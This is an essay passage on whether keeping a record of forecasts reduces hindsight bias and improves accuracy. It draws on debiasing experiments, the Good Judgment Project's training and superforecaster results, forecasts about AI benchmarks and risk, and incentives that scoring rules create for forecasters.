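A score measures how good the researcher's past forecasts were, but she probably also hopes that keeping score will improve her future ones. People who recommend keeping a record say it reduces hindsight bias and makes forecasters more accurate and less dogmatic. Psychologists have tested these claims mostly on people who were not forecasting AI, and the evidence is better for some claims than for others.

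### Rereading old notes

Rereading a written forecast corrects a false memory of it. Rereading old notes may also make the outcome seem less obvious. Davies (1987) reports in *Reduction of hindsight bias by restoration of foresight perspective* that people showed less hindsight bias after rereading notes they had made before they knew the outcome. This makes sense if Roese and Vohs are right that news of an outcome mainly revives the memories that fit it. If the researcher's January note mentions the receipts in shoeboxes, rereading it will remind the researcher of that obstacle in a way that a bare "5%" would not.

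Writing down reasons may help even if the forecaster never sees the note again. In *Hindsight bias*, Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988) asked people factual questions about physical quantities and had them give reasons for some of their answers. When people later tried to recall their answers, knowing the right ones, they showed less hindsight bias on the answers they had given reasons for.

People who kept no notes can try to reduce hindsight bias by imagining how things might have gone differently. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff published three experiments in which people judged how predictable some scientific results had been. People who knew the results tended to think they would have foreseen them, but less so if they had to consider how the research could have turned out otherwise. *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues, 1988) describes a similar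 experiment with 194 neuropsychologists, who read a case history and estimated the probability of three diagnoses. Some knew which diagnosis was right and had to say what they would have estimated without knowing. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they also had to list a reason why each diagnosis might be correct.

The researcher could therefore ask herself how the bakery trial might have failed, but she should be careful with the answer. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that people who consider an opposite outcome may simply choose a number nearer the middle of the scale. That would help someone who gave an outcome a 40% chance and now remembers giving it 70%, but someone who gave it 5% and now remembers 10% would move further from the original figure.

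Imagining alternatives can also lead people to give probabilities that contradict each other. Some experts did this in Tetlock and Lebow's 2001 study of the Cuban missile crisis, *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*. Suppose the researcher thinks of three ways the bakery trial could have failed: lost receipts (25%), a software fault (25%) and an owner who gives up (20%). Each seems plausible on its own. If she also thinks success had a 45% chance, her numbers add up to 115%. She can catch the mistake by checking the total, but she still has to decide which numbers to lower.

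Some people can correct for the bias without notes if an experimenter asks them to, though Fischhoff's readers mostly couldn't. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome put its probability at 59% on average. When the experimenters then asked them to judge it as if they didn't know the outcome, the average fell to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual bias.

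Teaching people about their own judgement may not reduce hindsight bias. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, 399 people did a task and then recalled how confident they had been beforehand. Their memories had shifted towards how well they had done, with a *d* of 0.36, about the average for hindsight bias. Training meant to improve their self-knowledge made no significant difference to this shift. A written record of their original confidence would have let them check it instead of relying on memory.

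### An hour of training

The best evidence on accuracy comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The project randomly chose who would receive about 45 minutes of training in probability and who would work in a team.

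The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question. The project used a scale on which the worst score is 2. The figures here are half the published ones, so the worst score is 1.

| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.195 | 0.180 |
| Working in a team | 0.160 | 0.140 |

Over the four years of the tournament, forecasters with this training scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones. The project assigned people at random, so the training very probably caused the improvement, and teamwork very probably improved scores too.

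The most useful lesson seems to have been to start from a comparison class, which means finding out how often similar things have happened before. Someone forecasting whether an AI company will release a model on time would first look up how often the company had met its earlier dates. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which lessons they used. Forecasts based on comparison classes were more accurate than others. Forecasts that drew on a review of past mistakes were less accurate, probably because people turned to these reviews after forecasting badly. These results are weaker evidence than the trial, since forecasters chose which lessons to use.

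Training didn't help with every question. One question was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, which was how often such things had happened before, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without incident. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Although the trained teams had reasoned mostly as they should have, they scored 0.72, worse than the 0.66 scored by untrained people working alone.

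The trial also can't show what keeping a record does, because everyone in it had one. Every volunteer, trained or not, could see their own Brier score and a leaderboard. The nearest thing to a test is a comparison between newcomers and returning volunteers, who already had a year of scored forecasts but weren't significantly more accurate. People who forecast the same question more often did better, but that may be because they were more motivated.

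Other evidence is more encouraging. Feedback improved people's calibration in several shorter experiments. Mellers and colleagues also point to weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who are well calibrated and repeatedly find out whether they were right. But people with poor judgement seldom become expert bridge players, so good calibration may not come entirely from practice.

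*Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes two rounds of forecasting by public health practitioners in England during the COVID-19 pandemic. On a scale where 0 is no better than having no information and 1 is perfect, the median score rose from 0.27 to 0.40. But only nine of the 17 participants returned for the second round, and three of those nine did worse than in the first.

### Copying good forecasters

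After the first year, the Good Judgment Project put its 60 best forecasters into five teams and called them superforecasters. Their average score in the middle weeks of a question was 0.095, much better than the 0.140 for ordinary trained teams (lower is better). They were chosen for their results in one year and did just as well the next, so their success wasn't just luck.

It is much harder to tell how much the special teams helped the superforecasters, because the project didn't leave a random half of its best forecasters in ordinary teams for comparison. The superforecasters also worked far harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question when ordinary teams made 1.6. The researcher therefore can't conclude that joining a team of superforecasters would make her one. An organisation can still conclude that good forecasters are worth finding, and Atanasov (2023) reports that their skill may matter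 more to a group's accuracy than the method used to collect or combine the forecasts.

The same problem affects advice on how to revise forecasts. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 of the project's volunteers on 481 questions. The average volunteer made two forecasts per question, 20 percentage points apart. The most accurate volunteers revised more often and in smaller steps. According to the study's model, an untrained volunteer with average habits would score 0.18 (again halving the published figures), and one who differed only in revising by 10 points at a time would score 0.165.

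Volunteers who took small steps were ahead mainly because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. Their lead therefore doesn't show that everyone should take smaller steps. Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated each person's last forecast on a question as if all their steps had been larger or smaller. Steps 20% to 30% larger would have improved the average score by just 0.3%. This seems to conflict with Augenblick and Rabin's finding that volunteers in the same tournament moved their forecasts about 20% too much, but Augenblick and Rabin counted every change in a forecast, while the recalculation covered only final forecasts.

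Frequent revision looks like a better habit to copy. Volunteers who revised often started no better than the rest but finished ahead. That may be because they followed the news more closely, in which case revising often without following the news would not help.

According to Scientific American, forecasters whom the project randomly chose for training later made smaller, more frequent revisions and were more accurate. But the training also taught them to use comparison classes, so they may have made smaller revisions because their initial forecasts were better.

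### Slower lessons for AI forecasters

The researcher may not gain as much from practice as the project's volunteers did. Half of their questions closed within 81 days, and the average volunteer in the study of revisions attempted 113 questions. She has 20 results, and several of them may reflect the same advance in language models. Many of her forecasts also take a year or more to resolve, so she is already forecasting the next generation of AI when she learns that she was too sceptical about the last one.

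A direct test would randomly assign some AI researchers to record forecasts and see their scores, and others to do neither, then ask both groups the same new questions. The Good Judgment Project is not a substitute for such a test, because it asked mostly about world politics and gave every participant a score.

People who record their AI forecasts have improved in some cases but not others. After the first year of his contest, Jacob Steinhardt forecast the second year well. The Hypermind forecasters had the same results to learn from, but their MMLU forecasts were again far too low. Ajeya Cotra's dated forecast let her see within weeks that she had underestimated AI's time horizon, but she had made such mistakes before, as the word "again" in her post's title acknowledges. Nobody knows how any of these people would have done without a record.

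### Less dogmatic or more moderate?

Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes have also studied whether forecasting changes people's political opinions. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), gives the example of someone who says that Donald Trump will either start a ruinous trade war or save American factory workers. In a tournament, that person has to give probabilities instead and find out how accurate those probabilities were.

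*Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers recruited people for a tournament lasting several months and randomly assigned only some of them to make forecasts. One question was whether Trump would announce America's withdrawal from a Pacific trade agreement in his first 100 days. By the end, the forecasters held more moderate views on a range of policies and were less inclined to think the other side was full of extremists.

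Harford suggests that forecasting shows people how little they understand. Most people think they know how a flushing toilet works until somebody asks them to explain it. Explaining a health-care law has a similar effect, and it also makes people's opinions of the law more moderate. A person who is certain that AI will replace accountants might become less certain after trying to say which firm will go first, who will sign the accounts and what will happen when the tax office finds an error.

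The evidence may be weaker than it sounds. Good Judgment says the tournament lasted two years and compares non-forecasters with participants who "actively engaged" in it. If researchers assign 100 people to forecast and the 40 most partisan drop out, the other 60 will look more moderate even if nobody has changed their mind. Neither Harford nor Good Judgment reports how far opinions moved, so the effect could also be real but small.

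Moderate opinions aren't always accurate, as Harford acknowledges. If one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%, moving to 5% would make them less polarised, but might leave at least one of them further from the truth. Participants hardly changed their estimates in the 2022 tournament on existential risk or in the eight-week project that followed it. Those studies don't contradict the experiment, because they had no comparison group of non-forecasters and measured estimates of risk instead of policy views. But they make it doubtful that a tournament could settle arguments about AI risk.

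### Near questions and distant ones

People want to use forecasters' records on near-term questions to decide whom to trust about distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute measured each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had come due, and compared it with their estimates of various existential risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters weren't consistently more or less worried than the others.

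This doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant to distant questions, because the test was weak. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so someone could have scored well by being right about other subjects, such as hydrogen prices.

But a much longer record on AI benchmarks might not help either. The worried group and the sceptics in the eight-week project disagreed much less about what AI would be able to do than about what would follow. If both groups give a benchmark result a 60% chance, a listener who trusted them equally before should still trust them equally whatever the result. The record can help the listener choose between them only if they give different probabilities to some near-term event.

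More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on AI risk, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, that would support the experts' view of how soon AGI would arrive, but it would be little evidence of whether AGI will be dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on existential risk.

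### Reasons not to keep score

Even if a record would improve someone's judgement, publishing one may not be in their interest. In Tetlock (2015), *Edge Master Class 2015*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod says an analyst who claims 95% and is right does fine, but "Saying 100 percent and being right means you're the go-to person." The psychologist Daniel Kahneman adds that someone who is 95% sure may do best by claiming certainty.

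A Brier score does little to discourage analysts from exaggerating their confidence. If an analyst thinks an event is 95% likely, her expected penalty is 0.0475 for reporting 95% and 0.05 for reporting 100%, so even a small gain in reputation could make the exaggeration worthwhile. The logarithmic score discourages it far more, because reporting 100% would give her a 5% chance of an infinite penalty.

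A person who fears being wrong can also say nothing, or say only that something "might happen", which can mean anything from 10% to 90%, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). Tetlock remarked that political scientists were somewhat averse to his tournament, while software engineers were heavily overrepresented among the superforecasters. This was an impression rather than a study's finding, but it is plausible, because a professor with a reputation for insight gains little by beating volunteers and could be embarrassed by losing to them.

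She could also answer only the easy questions. The Good Judgment Project discouraged this by giving anyone who skipped a question the average score of the people in their group who had answered it. Suppose the average is 0.02 on an easy question and 0.30 on a hard one, and she matches the average on the easy question but skips the hard one. She would score 0.02 if only her answers counted, but under the project's rule she gets 0.16, the same as the group. To beat the group, she has to answer questions on which she thinks she knows more than the others.

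When forecasters have answered different questions, it helps to compare each of them with a simple baseline. The usual measure, which the English public health tournaments used, is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score).

Suppose one person forecasts rare events that happen 5% of the time and gets a Brier score of 0.045. Always forecasting 5% would score 0.0475, so her skill is only about 0.05. Another person forecasts events that are close to coin tosses and scores 0.20. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so his skill is 0.20, even though his Brier score is much worse than hers. For AI benchmarks, the obvious baseline is the existing trend, which the typical participant in the 2022 tournament failed to beat.

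Neither method stops forecasters from grading their own predictions leniently. The State of AI Report, for example, counted one of its predictions as correct although the model it cited had missed the stated target. An outside judge has less reason to be lenient, especially one who sees the wording of each forecast and the evidence but not the probability. A researcher who gave an event 90% would like a borderline case to count as a "yes", but a judge who doesn't know her number can't tell which ruling would help her.

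Better rules won't persuade someone who refuses to take part. The Good Judgment Project couldn't pay people for accuracy, so its volunteers competed for status, which a famous AI researcher has less to gain from than an unknown software engineer. The researcher can still keep a private record and learn from it without risking her reputation, but nobody else can use it to decide whether to believe her.
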